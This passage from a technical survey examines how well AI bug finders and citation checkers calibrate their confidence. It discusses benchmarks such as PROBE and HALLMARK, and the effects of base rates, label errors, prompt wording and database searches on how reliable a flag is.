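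Developers' reactions would be more informative if the company also recorded each finding's confidence. If developers fixed 60% of the findings scored 95 and only 30% of those scored 80, the score would probably have some discrimination. With the plugin's scale, however, the difference could also come from importance, because the scale gives important flaws higher scores and developers may fix them more often. Testing calibration would require establishing whether each flaw was real, regardless of what the developer did about it.

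Developers also never react to findings scored below 80, because the plugin doesn't post them. Their reactions therefore can't show whether findings scored 60, for example, are real 30% or 90% of the time, which one would need to know to judge whether 80 is a good cutoff. A company could find out by having engineers investigate a random sample of findings from above and below the cutoff without seeing the scores. If every finding took an hour, as some took Trębacz, a sample of 200 would take one engineer five weeks.

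## Bug finding across whole code repositories: what counts as a real bug

Developers' reactions to a review comment rarely show whether the flaw was real. A project's later history gives firmer evidence, because maintainers eventually fix many of its bugs. *PROBE*, published in October 2026 by Marco Paina and colleagues at LogicStar.ai and ETH Zurich, uses these fixes to score AI agents that search a project's whole code repository. Its results concern individual flags, which the paper calls findings, rather than verdicts on whole programs.

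### Building an answer key from later fixes

The team took snapshots of 20 open-source Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories from 1 January 2025 and went through the 13,254 changes that maintainers made over the next 18 months. Simple rules and a language model picked out 4,296 fixes, and the model split these into separate bugs. An AI agent then checked whether each bug already existed in the January 2025 code, since no finder could report a bug introduced later. This left 2,457 reference bugs.

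Ten models audited the old code. When the team simply asked two of them to audit a whole repository, each reported fewer than 100 findings across all 20 projects. The team therefore divided the files into 740 batches and ran a separate session on each. The agent received the source of its batch, a summary of the project and excerpts of related code, but had no access to the internet or the project's history. For each finding, it gave the file and line numbers, a description of the faulty behaviour, a severity rating and a confidence label.

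To match findings to fixes, a program compares each finding with every reference bug from the same repository on six measures of similarity, such as overlapping lines and similar descriptions. If a pair passes the threshold on any measure, Gemini 3.5 Flash decides whether fixing one of the two bugs would also fix the other. In each run of a test with 67 matches that experts had confirmed, this procedure found 65 or 66 of them and added at most one false match, so matching errors can explain little of the results that follow.

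For each of the nine models that audited all 20 repositories, between 4.8% and 8.1% of findings matched a maintainer's fix. Claude Opus 5 reached 10.0%, but it audited only five repositories, and several other models did about as well on those five. Giving a model more time to reason raised recall, mainly because the model reported more findings, and barely changed precision. The best run recovered only 20.8% of the reference bugs.

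### Testing the findings that nobody had fixed

A finding without a match may be false, or it may be a real bug that nobody has fixed. To tell these apart, the team drew 100 findings from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of AI judges. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every finding separately. If they disagreed on a finding, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra judged it too, and if those two also disagreed, the result was inconclusive.

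Each judge works in a copy of the old repository and tries to write a short program that triggers the bug. The program has to use the software as a user would, because almost any internal function will misbehave if given contrived input directly. The project must also support the input, so behaviour that the documentation describes as intended doesn't count. If a demonstration is infeasible, for example because it needs a full disk, a judge may confirm the bug by reasoning alone, but only with low confidence.

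The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a fix and 84% of those that did not. Of all 900 findings, it confirmed 731, rejected 130 and left 39 inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive findings, it judged 85% to be real.

One of the paper's authors graded 180 of these findings without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which model had reported them. The author and the panel both reached a decision on 131 findings and agreed on 93% of those. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. In all nine disagreements, the panel had confirmed a finding that the author rejected, which suggests that the panel is somewhat lenient. The panel judged 85% of the 131 findings to be real bugs, and the author judged 79% to be real.

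The author was also unsure about 43 of the 180. The author's share of real bugs would be 57% if none of those were real and 81% if all of them were. The 93% agreement figure leaves out this uncertainty, which is larger than the difference between the author and the panel.

The share of findings that the panel considered valid also varied greatly by model. It was 89% to 95% for GPT-5.4, the three GPT-5.6 models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, but only 73% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 71% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 5. A stated confidence of 85% on every finding would be ten points too low for GPT-5.4 and 21 points too high for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between these two models is much smaller when findings are compared with the maintainers' fixes, which matched 6.9% of GPT-5.4's findings and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

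### One stated probability, several standards

Suppose a bug finder gives every finding a confidence of 0.85, and the panel's overall rate applies to it. If "real" means that the panel confirms the bug, the confidence is calibrated. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is $0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 0.13$. If "real" means that maintainers fixed the bug within 18 months, even the best match rate of 8.1% makes the confidence more than ten times too high. The ECE is then 0.77, and the Brier score is

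$$(0.85-0.081)^2 + 0.081 \times 0.919 \approx 0.67.$$

The critic and its findings are the same in both calculations.

The 18-month window makes the second standard too harsh, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs after the window closes. Paina's team fitted three curves to the timing of the fixes and estimated that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the original bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. If a finder reported exactly those bugs, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the 2,457 known fixes. Adjusting the agents' typical match rate of 7% to account for fixes expected within ten years raises it to between 21% and 27%.

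| Meaning of "real" | Share of findings that are real | Excess of a stated 85% |
|---|---|---|
| The panel confirms the bug | 85% | None |
| Maintainers fix it within ten years (estimate) | 21% to 27% | 58 to 64 points |
| Maintainers fixed it within 18 months | 4.8% to 8.1% | 77 to 80 points |

The ten-year estimate assumes that maintainers keep up their current pace. Without a time limit, the three curves imply between 13,000 and almost 750,000 eventual fixes, so we can't tell from the data how many bugs the repositories contain.

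These differences could change which findings a developer sees. Under the figures used earlier for code reviewers, a finding was worth showing if its probability of being real exceeded 21%. A typical finding's probability is well above that threshold by the panel's standard, close to it by the ten-year standard and far below it by the 18-month standard. The formula assumes that a real finding saves somebody time, but a true report may not save any if nobody cares to fix the behaviour it describes.

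Agents also find different kinds of bugs than maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons account for 18.5% of agents' findings but only 9.9% of maintainers' fixes. Missing branches, where code handles some supported kinds of input but omits another, account for 7.7% of findings and 18.0% of fixes. *PROBE* also found that maintainers more often fix bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when a person looks at the output, which an agent reading code could easily miss.

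*Active-SWE* (2026) found a similar mismatch even when agents received the files that contained a known bug. Human experts compared the agents' validated bugs with the known ones and found that 48.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's matched, as did 15.6% of GLM-5.2's and 9.6% of GPT-5.5's.

Maintainers' responses to bug reports are a better guide to what they consider real than whether they fixed a bug, because they may never have heard about an unfixed one. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) reported bugs in ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They used an agent that writes property-based tests, which check a rule on many generated inputs. They filed 136 reports, not counting 44 bugs that other people had also reported. Maintainers confirmed 65 (and fixed 23 of these), rejected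 3, and had not answered the other 68. They confirmed 96% of the reports they answered but only 48% of all reports, so a critic calibrated to one figure would be badly miscalibrated to the other.

A bug can also be real but not worth reporting. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agent with an older model on 100 Python packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged that 56% described valid bugs, but only 32% were both valid and worth sending to maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed before discussing a report, with a kappa of 0.31 between their initial verdicts.

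Real bugs are hard to identify partly because code alone doesn't show what its authors intended. In one case, the agent tested the rule that Easter must fall on a Sunday and found a function that returned other days under the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of the different calendar systems, though they agreed it was confusing. The agent had observed the behaviour correctly and was wrong only about whether it was a bug.

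For security reports, reviewers must also decide whether a bug is dangerous. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes five issues in curl that Anthropic's Mythos model had reported as vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability and called another "just a bug". The other three were shortcomings that the documentation already described. That makes the model's precision one in five for vulnerabilities and two in five for bugs of any kind.

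### High, medium and low confidence

Agents given *PROBE*'s audit prompt rate their confidence as "High", "Medium" or "Low". An agent should choose "High" only if it can name the input or calling code that triggers the bug and has checked for obvious safeguards. "Medium" is for a plausible bug whose explanation depends on at least one unverified assumption. "Low" is for code that resembles a known kind of mistake when the agent can't rule out that something elsewhere prevents the failure. Agents should still report such doubtful cases because a later check will filter them.

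According to the prompt, the agent should not mark most findings "High", because it hasn't run the code, has seen only part of the project, and has usually left some assumption unchecked. It should choose "Medium" where it would otherwise default to "High", and use "Low" freely.

This advice could make the strongest models underconfident by the panel's standard. The panel considered 95% of GPT-5.4's decided findings valid. If GPT-5.4 marked many of them "Low" out of caution, most of the findings a developer missed by ignoring that category could be real bugs. The advice suits Claude Sonnet 5 better, since the panel rejected about a third of its findings.

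*PROBE* does not report whether the confidence labels predicted validity. Neither the main text nor the appendices break down the panel's verdicts or the matches by label. The sampled findings have both a label and a panel verdict, so a table could show whether "High" findings were real more often than "Low" ones. Measuring calibration would also require assigning a probability to each label.

Maaz and colleagues offer the nearest comparison. They had Claude Opus 4.1 score the agent's reports out of 15, using a rubric designed to rank important, valid bugs highest, and then reviewed all 21 reports that got full marks. Eighteen (86%) were valid, compared with 56% in the earlier sample, and 17 (81%) were both valid and worth reporting, compared with 32%. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval for validity is wide, about 64% to 97%, and overlaps the earlier sample's interval of 42%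 to 70%. The increase in the share worth reporting is clearer. However, the score combines validity with priority, and the reviewers knew that these reports had full marks.

### Does repetition mean that a bug is real?

Repeating an audit provides a confidence signal without asking the model how confident it is. If ten runs of the same audit all report a bug, a developer might reasonably trust that report more than one that appears in only a single run.

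*PROBE* ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on the same code. On average, only 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another given run. Measured against maintainers' fixes, precision was 7.0% for a single run and 10.5% for findings that appeared in all ten. Repetition was therefore some evidence that a finding was real by the maintainers' standard, but treating a finding as certain because it appeared in all ten runs would be far too confident. *PROBE* doesn't measure how repetition affects validity by the panel's standard, where there is much less room for improvement.

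Requiring all ten runs to report a bug also discards many real bugs that the model finds only some of the time. If each run reports a certain bug with probability $r$, and the runs are independent, all ten report it with probability $r^{10}$. That is about 35% when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.1% when $r$ is 0.5.

The frequency of a finding estimates $r$, the chance that the model reports it, not the chance that it is real. Suppose an agent notices a real bug in 60% of runs, and a misleading function name causes it to report a false bug in 60% of runs too. Both are equally likely to appear in all ten runs, so unanimity doesn't help distinguish the real bug from the false one. More runs of the same model would estimate these reporting rates more precisely but would not correct the model's errors.

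*PROBE* found strong signs of shared habits in what models report. Even within a single type of bug, Luna's runs typically overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with maintainers' fixes. Other models found 87% of the reference bugs that all nine Luna runs had reported, but only 5% of those that none of the nine had. These bugs are in the answer key, so this pattern mainly shows that the same bugs are easy for different models. It also makes agreement between two different models weaker evidence that a bug is real than agreement between two independent observers would be.

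*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found a much stronger association between repetition and a match with the answer key. Snyk, a security company, used its own scanner's findings as the answer key and ran each model configuration five times. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 of the 161 unmatched findings (14%). Of all the findings that appeared in every run, 86% had a match, compared with 15% of the others.

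Part of this difference may come from how Snyk counted. An unmatched finding counted as a repeat only if it had the same file, line and vulnerability type, so the same flaw reported one line away would count as new. The presence or absence of a scanner match also doesn't prove whether a vulnerability is real. Matches may occur simply because the models and the scanner recognize the same familiar patterns.

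Findings that appear in only a few runs can also be important. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) counted 243 distinct findings across ten identical runs of another bug finder, which draws on past security patches. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The ten runs together found four of five vulnerabilities the researchers looked for, while a typical run found only one. A filter that kept only findings from every run would probably have removed most of the four.

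There is nevertheless a reason to be more suspicious of findings that appear only after many runs. Luna's first five runs produced 5,689 distinct findings, and the next five raised the total to 7,472. The statistical model that best fits this growth gives each possible finding its own probability of appearing and predicts that new ones will never run out. A repository contains only a finite number of real bugs, $U$. If repeated runs produce $K$ distinct findings, at least

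$$1-\frac{U}{K}$$

of them must be false once $K$ exceeds $U$. Nobody knows $U$, so the formula doesn't show when this begins. It applies to the accumulated list, not to any single run, which could keep reporting the same real bugs.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of *PROBE*'s reference bugs are wrong. One author checked 100 of them by hand and rejected 12. GPT-5.6 Terra rejected 17 of the same 100, but the two had only six rejections in common, so their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.29). The team kept the whole set because it had no reliable way to decide which entries to remove. If about 12% of the entries are wrong, a finder that reported every genuine reference bug and none of the wrong ones would have a measured recall of about 88%.

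Wrong labels also distort calibration. Let $q$ be the true share of real flaws among findings at a given confidence, $\alpha$ the share of real flaws that the answer key labels false, and $\beta$ the share of false findings that it labels real. The observed share is

$$\tilde q = (1-\alpha)q + \beta(1-q).$$

If both label error rates are 10%, a group of findings in which 95% are real bugs will appear to have 86%, and a group with 5% will appear to have 14%. A perfectly calibrated critic will therefore look overconfident about the findings it considers most likely to be real and underconfident about those it considers least likely. Recalibrating it to these labels would make its correct probabilities wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* confirmed in experiments that recalibrating without correcting for label errors can make calibration worse.

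When the error rates are known, solving the formula for $q$ removes the distortion:

$$q = \frac{\tilde q - \beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a related correction and notes that it requires knowing only the average rate of label errors at each confidence level, not which labels are wrong.

This correction would be unreliable for bug finding if maintainers' fixes were used as the labels. About 92% of the findings the panel judged valid have no matching fix, so $\alpha$ is about 0.92, and $\beta$ is about 0.02. The denominator, $1-\alpha-\beta$, is then only 0.06, so an error of one percentage point in the match rate changes the corrected share by about 16 points. The formula also assumes that every real bug is equally likely to lack a matching fix, but maintainers fix some types of bugs far more often than others.

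Label errors can reverse the direction of miscalibration with little effect on ECE. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on clean labels and found that its confidence was on average 6.6 points too high, with an ECE of 7.0%. After the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels used for training and for adjusting the confidence, the classifier's confidence was 4.6 points too low, but its ECE barely changed, at 6.4%. With 40% of the labels wrong, its confidence was 24.3 points too low. These results concern a classifier's verdicts and come from one run at each noise level, but a team that tuned a bug finder on unreliable labels and checked only its ECE could miss a similar reversal.

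## AI citation checkers: high confidence whether right or wrong

Checking whether a cited paper exists is usually easier than checking whether odd behaviour in a program is a bug, so citations allow a cleaner test of confidence. In *HALLMARK*, Reizinger and Brendel (2026) had language models judge each bibliography entry as valid or fabricated and state their confidence. A verdict of "fabricated" is close to flagging a flaw, but the paper's calibration figures combine these verdicts with verdicts of "valid".

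### The entries and the prompt

Of the benchmark's 2,526 entries, 1,036 are valid, and most of these describe papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 contain one of 14 kinds of error. Some errors are easy to check, such as a publication date in the future or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) that leads nowhere. Other entries combine real authors with an invented title, give a real paper the wrong authors, or change a word or two of a real title, as in "Attention Is All You Want". Some describe plausible but entirely invented papers. Reizinger and Brendel made most of the faulty entries by altering real ones. They also had language models invent some, wrote others by hand, and collected 108 from real incidents. All 14 kinds count as fabricated, even when the cited paper exists.

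Twelve models received the same prompt and had no access to databases. The prompt describes the 14 kinds of error and has the model consider whether the title, authors, venue, year and DOI are plausible. The model returns a label ("VALID", "HALLUCINATED" or "UNCERTAIN"), a confidence from 0 to 1, the kind of error and a brief reason. The prompt doesn't define the confidence score or give the number of fabricated entries, so each model has to make its own assumption about how common fabrication is.

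An audit against live databases found that the benchmark had labelled 52 real papers as fabricated, and Reizinger and Brendel corrected these labels. When they showed the 52 papers to three language models, the majority verdict was right for only 17, so a panel of these models would have left most of the wrong labels in place. On 80 fabricated references from real incidents, the majority verdict was right 97.5% of the time.

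### Calibration on the test set

The main results come from 1,119 entries, 606 of them (54%) fabricated. Reizinger and Brendel calculate ECE over all of a model's verdicts, with ten confidence bins. As a rough guide, they call an ECE below 0.05 excellent and one above 0.2 unreliable. The last two columns of the table follow from the detection and false positive rates.

| Model | ECE | Fabricated entries flagged | Valid entries flagged | Flags that are right | "Valid" verdicts that are right |
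|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.041 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 87% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.052 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.190 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.297 | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 0.3 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 74% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest false positive rate of the twelve models but one of the worst ECEs. It rarely flags an entry, so it rarely flags a real paper, but it also passes more than half of the fabricated ones as valid. About 69% of its verdicts are right. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE of 0.297 implies an average confidence of about 0.99. At that confidence, its flags would be overconfident by about 7 percentage points and its "valid" verdicts by almost 40, so most of its calibration error would come from entries it didn't flag.

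DeepSeek-V3.2 has a similar ECE for the opposite reason. It flags most of the valid entries, so its flags are much less reliable than Gemini's. ECE over all verdicts can't distinguish these two cases, although an editor who checks only the flagged entries would see very different results. This ECE also doesn't show whether the flags of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are as well calibrated as their verdicts overall. Their flags and "valid" verdicts are similarly accurate, which is encouraging, but a separate ECE for flags would measure this directly.

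### Why a constant 0.95 cannot be rescued

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, two models with publicly available weights, each had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. Mean confidence was higher on correct verdicts than on incorrect ones by only 0.001 for DeepSeek and 0.008 for Qwen.

A confidence threshold can help only if wrong verdicts tend to fall below it. Setting aside the least confident tenth of DeepSeek's verdicts reduces its false positive rate from 70.2% to 69.9%. Doing the same for Opus 4.7 reduces its rate from 15.4% to 9.8%.

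The AUROC figures are consistent with this. To calculate them, one converts each answer into a probability of fabrication, so that "fabricated" at 0.95 becomes 0.95 and "valid" at 0.95 becomes 0.05. AUROC then measures how well that probability separates fabricated entries from valid ones. If a verifier gave only its verdict and no confidence, its AUROC would be

$$\frac{\text{detection rate} + 1 - \text{false positive rate}}{2}.$$

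For DeepSeek this is $(0.911 + 0.298)/2 = 0.605$, and its measured AUROC is 0.609, so its confidence adds almost nothing to its verdict. Qwen's confidence raises AUROC a little more, from 0.664 to 0.695, and Sonnet 4.6's raises it from 0.878 to 0.927.

Rescaling DeepSeek's confidence doesn't help an editor tell right verdicts from wrong ones either. About 63% of its verdicts on the test set are right, so replacing every 0.95 with 0.63 would remove most of its calibration error. But nearly every entry would still have the same confidence, and an editor would learn from it only how often DeepSeek is right on average. Assigning 0.61 to flags and 0.74 to "valid" verdicts would be slightly more informative, but the added information would come from the verdict, not from the model's original confidence. The fitted corrections in a later section have the same limit.

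Reizinger and Brendel also tested four smaller Qwen3 models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. These did no better, and the largest of the four was no better than the smallest. Each flagged more than 95% of all entries, valid or not, with a median confidence of 0.95.

### What 90% means in a real bibliography

Even perfect calibration on the test set would not carry over to a typical bibliography, because far fewer of its entries are fabricated. Suppose a verifier gives some entries a 90% probability of being fabricated, and exactly 90% of those in the test set are. Let $\pi$ be the base rate in the test set and $\pi'$ the base rate where someone uses the verifier. By Bayes' rule, the test-set probability $p$ should become

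$$p' = \frac{L\pi'}{L\pi' + 1 - \pi'}, \qquad L = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

$L$, the strength of the evidence, is how many times more often the verifier gives this response to a fabricated entry than to a valid one. The test set has 606 fabricated and 513 valid entries, so the odds that an entry is fabricated are 1.18 before anyone looks at the verdict. A probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, which gives $L = 9/1.18 = 7.6$.

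Reizinger and Brendel take 2% as a realistic base rate for papers at a conference, so the odds before the verdict are $0.02/0.98 = 0.0204$. Multiplying by 7.6 gives odds of 0.155, and the probability that a flagged entry is invalid is $0.155/1.155$, or about 13%. The verifier's response and the strength of the evidence are the same in both settings, but at the 2% base rate valid entries are so much more common that they produce most of the flags.

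| Base rate of fabrication | What 90% on the test set becomes | What 99% on the test set becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (references that GPT-3.5 wrote) | 90% | 99% |
| 18% (references that GPT-4 wrote) | 63% | 95% |
| 2% (assumed rate at a conference) | 13% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |

The first two base rates come from 636 ChatGPT references that Walters and Wilder checked by hand in 2023. They show that a verifier's test-set confidence can be about right for one use and far too high for another. At a base rate of 2%, an entry would need a test-set probability of 99.8% to reach 90%. Users can't pick out such entries from the scores of a model that usually writes 0.95.

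The paper's precision figures agree with this calculation. At a base rate of 2%, the paper reports precision of 10.7% for Opus 4.7 and 10.4% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 87% for both on the test set. A flag that is 90% likely to be right on the test set is slightly stronger evidence than these two models' average flag, so 13% is about as expected. Precision is 4.0% for GPT-5.1, 2.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of the twelve. The paper also uses Bayes' rule to derive these figures from its test-set error rates, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the error rates would be the same in practice.

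The true base rate may be well below 2%. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers with about 97 million references, or about 39 per paper. In early 2026, one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference. Even if each of those papers had ten, only about 0.1% of all references would be fabricated, as in the last row of the table. The audit may have missed some fabricated references, since the researchers validated its precision but not its recall. The rate may also be different for conference papers. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, found fabricated references in 53, or one in 91.

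A flag with a 13% chance of being right can be worth a quick check, but it is very poor grounds for rejecting a paper or accusing its author. Reizinger and Brendel advise against automatic rejection and want each flag to list the databases the verifier searched and what it found, so the author can rebut it.

The base rate also changes ECE, because it changes the share of verdicts that are right. At a 2% base rate, about 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts would be correct, since it rarely flags valid entries and nearly all entries would be valid. If its average confidence stayed at 0.99, its ECE would drop from 0.297 to about 0.05, close to the paper's threshold for "excellent". Yet five out of six of its flags would be false, which would have little effect on ECE because flags would be a small share of all verdicts.

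### When the strength of the evidence changes too

The correction by Bayes' rule assumes that a verifier responds to valid and fabricated entries in the same way wherever it is used. This assumption fails even within the benchmark. Averaged over 18 verifiers, the false positive rate was 44% for valid papers from ICML and 9% for those from CVPR, two large machine-learning conferences. None of the valid ICML entries has a DOI, while all of the valid CVPR entries do. A single correction for both conferences would overstate the reliability of a flag for ICML papers and understate it for CVPR papers. False alarms could be more common in real bibliographies than for either conference, because the researchers confirmed every valid entry in databases before adding it to the benchmark.

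The strength of the evidence also depends on what counts as fabricated. In four of the benchmark's 14 kinds of error, the cited paper exists but the entry gets details wrong, such as the conference or the full list of authors. These make up about a quarter of the fabricated entries. ICML's 2026 instructions do not count a wrong but real venue as a hallucination, while ICLR counts references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" as hallucinations. On a second test set of 831 entries, about 89% of Sonnet 4.6's flags were right under the benchmark's definition, but only about 67% were if flags on the four disputed kinds count as false accusations. A confidence of 90% would therefore be nearly right under the benchmark's definition but about 23 points too high under the narrower one.

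### Papers newer than the training data

A verifier without access to databases has to rely on what it learned in training. To test this on newer papers, Reizinger and Brendel collected 300 valid entries from 2024 and 2025 and added 148 fabricated ones. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 75.9% of the valid recent entries, compared with 41.1% of the older ones. It also caught more of the fabricated entries, 95.8% instead of 83.7%, but only because it flagged most entries of both kinds. Among papers from 2025, it flagged 99.3% of the valid entries and all of the fabricated ones, so a flag was almost useless for telling whether a paper existed.

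This shift makes a flag weaker evidence of a real flaw. The evidence strength of a GPT-5.1 flag, its detection rate divided by its false positive rate, falls from $0.837/0.411 = 2.04$ to $0.958/0.759 = 1.26$. At a base rate of 2%, the chance that a flag is right falls from 4.0% to 2.5%. Adjusting the old probabilities for the new base rate would not correct for this second change, because the formula holds $L$ fixed.

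Eight of the twelve models, including GPT-5.1, flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the valid recent papers. The two Claude models had similar false positive rates on older and recent papers, at 12.7% and 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7.2% and 7.3% for Opus 4.7. These two have the latest estimated training cutoffs, no later than August 2025 for Sonnet and October 2025 for Opus, so most of the "recent" papers could have been in their training data. The result therefore doesn't reliably show how they treat papers published after training.

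Sonnet 4.6 flagged 95.7% of valid biomedical papers from 2026, and Opus 4.7 flagged 94.8%. No model could have seen these papers in training. Across all the models tested on them, 89% of the false alarms included the date as a reason, such as 2026 being "in the future". False positive rates were much lower on valid biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, at 9.9% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Opus, so the unfamiliar subject was not the main problem.

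The two models may have stayed steady on the 2024 and 2025 papers because they had memorized those papers or because they judge unfamiliar ones better. To test this, Reizinger and Brendel gave each model the titles and years of 150 valid papers and asked for the authors and venue. Opus recalled 29% of them. It accepted 91% of the papers it recalled and 84% of those it didn't, which suggests that memory explains little of its low false positive rate. Sonnet accepted 87% of the papers it recalled and 50% of the rest, so memory may matter more for Sonnet, though Sonnet also answered "uncertain" for many papers it couldn't recall. The test may understate memory, because a model can recognize a full entry without being able to name its authors from the title. Reizinger and Brendel treat the result as preliminary.

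A late training cutoff doesn't by itself prevent false flags. GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, but it flagged 28% of the valid papers from 2024 and earlier in the same collection.

Reminding a model of its knowledge cutoff changes its answers but doesn't necessarily make them more discerning. When a longer prompt gave GPT-5.1 this reminder and asked it to answer "uncertain" where appropriate, it no longer flagged any valid recent paper, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent entries and 53% of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% and 9%, and its false positive rate on the recent entries it judged fell by about half.

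### Changes in the prompt and in the model behind a name

The false positive rates also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Reizinger and Brendel tried four versions on a sample of 150 entries. GPT-5.1 flagged 58.0% of the valid entries with the original prompt and 21.2% with a shorter one. Across the four models tested, changing the wording moved the rate by up to 37 percentage points, although the models' ranking barely changed.

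Calibration also varied with the wording of the prompt, but the gap between well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models remained. Sonnet 4.6's ECE ranged from 0.083 to 0.113 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.282 to 0.372. GPT-5.1's was 0.233 with the original prompt and 0.145 with a prompt that encouraged it to admit uncertainty, but the second prompt also led it to decline to judge 19% of the entries. Because ECE depends on both the model and the prompt, anyone who edits the prompt needs to measure it again.

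A model's behaviour can change even when its name and the prompt stay the same. Reizinger and Brendel ran the two Claude models on the same entries with the same settings in May and September 2026. Opus 4.7's false positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and its detection rate from 75.2% to 90.6%. At a base rate of 2%, the chance that one of its flags was right fell from about 18% to 11%. They attribute the difference to changes in the online service behind the model's name. The ECE of 0.052 comes from the September run, while the comparison between older and recent papers comes from May. A mapping from confidence to probability fitted in May could have been wrong by September without any visible sign of a change.

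### Why database searches raised false alarms

Letting a model search can make up for its limited memory, but it can also increase false positives. Reizinger and Brendel gave GPT-5.1 access to the bibliographic databases Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, with up to five lookups per entry. Its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. False positives increased more sharply for Sonnet 4.6 with a tool that searches several databases at once. It flagged 43.1% of the valid entries, about 3.4 times as many as it had from memory in the same month.

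The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match. Real papers are often missing from at least one database, so this rule produces false alarms. To isolate the effect of this rule, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that searched the same three databases for each title and applied different rules to the results.

| Rule for flagging an entry | Fabricated entries flagged | Valid entries flagged | Evidence strength of a flag |
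|---|---|---|---|
| At least one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% | 1.1 |
| Most databases have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% | 2.1 |
| All three databases have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 |

The false positive rates are roughly what we would expect if each database lacked 35% of the real papers, independently of the others. At least one would then lack a given real paper with probability $1 - 0.65^3 = 73\%$, and all three would with probability $0.35^3 = 4\%$. Failing to find a paper in one database is therefore almost no evidence that the citation is fabricated, but failing to find it in all three is fairly strong evidence. The strictest rule still misses most of the fabricated entries, because many of them use a real title and get some other detail wrong. Catching those requires comparing the authors, venue and year with the record the search finds.

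Other work on citations also treats failed searches with caution. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1% of references by title. Some references had no match even before language models were widely used, so the paper estimates fabrication from the increase over that earlier level and doesn't label individual references as fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark for citation checkers, notes that existing systems often make mistakes on references in nonstandard formats. For similar reasons, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends that a person review any dissertation reference that fails an automatic check.

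A search can also fail because the database is unavailable. During the experiments, the academic search service Semantic Scholar rejected requests that used the researchers' access key. A verifier that treats such a rejection as "no record found" will report the citation as fabricated without having checked it.

### How a checker's report improved calibration

Outside information helped much more when Reizinger and Brendel supplied it in organized form. Bibtex-updater, a checker they developed alongside the benchmark, searches several databases, compares each field of an entry with the best match and reports any mismatches. They ran it on every entry and put its report in GPT-5.1's prompt. The model's false positive rate fell from 41.1% to 14.4% and its ECE from 0.190 to 0.078, while its detection rate barely changed.

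Most of this improvement probably came from more accurate verdicts rather than lower confidence. The share of correct verdicts rose from about 72% to 85%. If GPT-5.1 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 0.91 without the report and 0.93 with it. If its confidence did stay this steady, its calibration would worsen again wherever the checker's reports were less useful.

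The checker's own confidence scores were badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395. About 88% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.12 of the error, and underconfidence must account for the rest. The reports still improved GPT-5.1's calibration, presumably because they also contained facts about the entry, such as which fields disagreed with the database.

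When an entry gave a real paper the wrong authors, the checker alone caught 98.5% of the errors, but GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8%, even with the checker's report. GPT-5.1 often dismissed a mismatch as a quirk of the database.

The false positive rate also depended on how the model received the information. When GPT-5.1 could choose whether to call the same checker, its rate on the test set was 47.0%, over three times the rate when every prompt included a report. Given the same choice on Walters and Wilder's ChatGPT references, it flagged only 4.5% of the valid entries. Those were journal articles that the checker could usually confirm, so the model seldom had to interpret a partial match.

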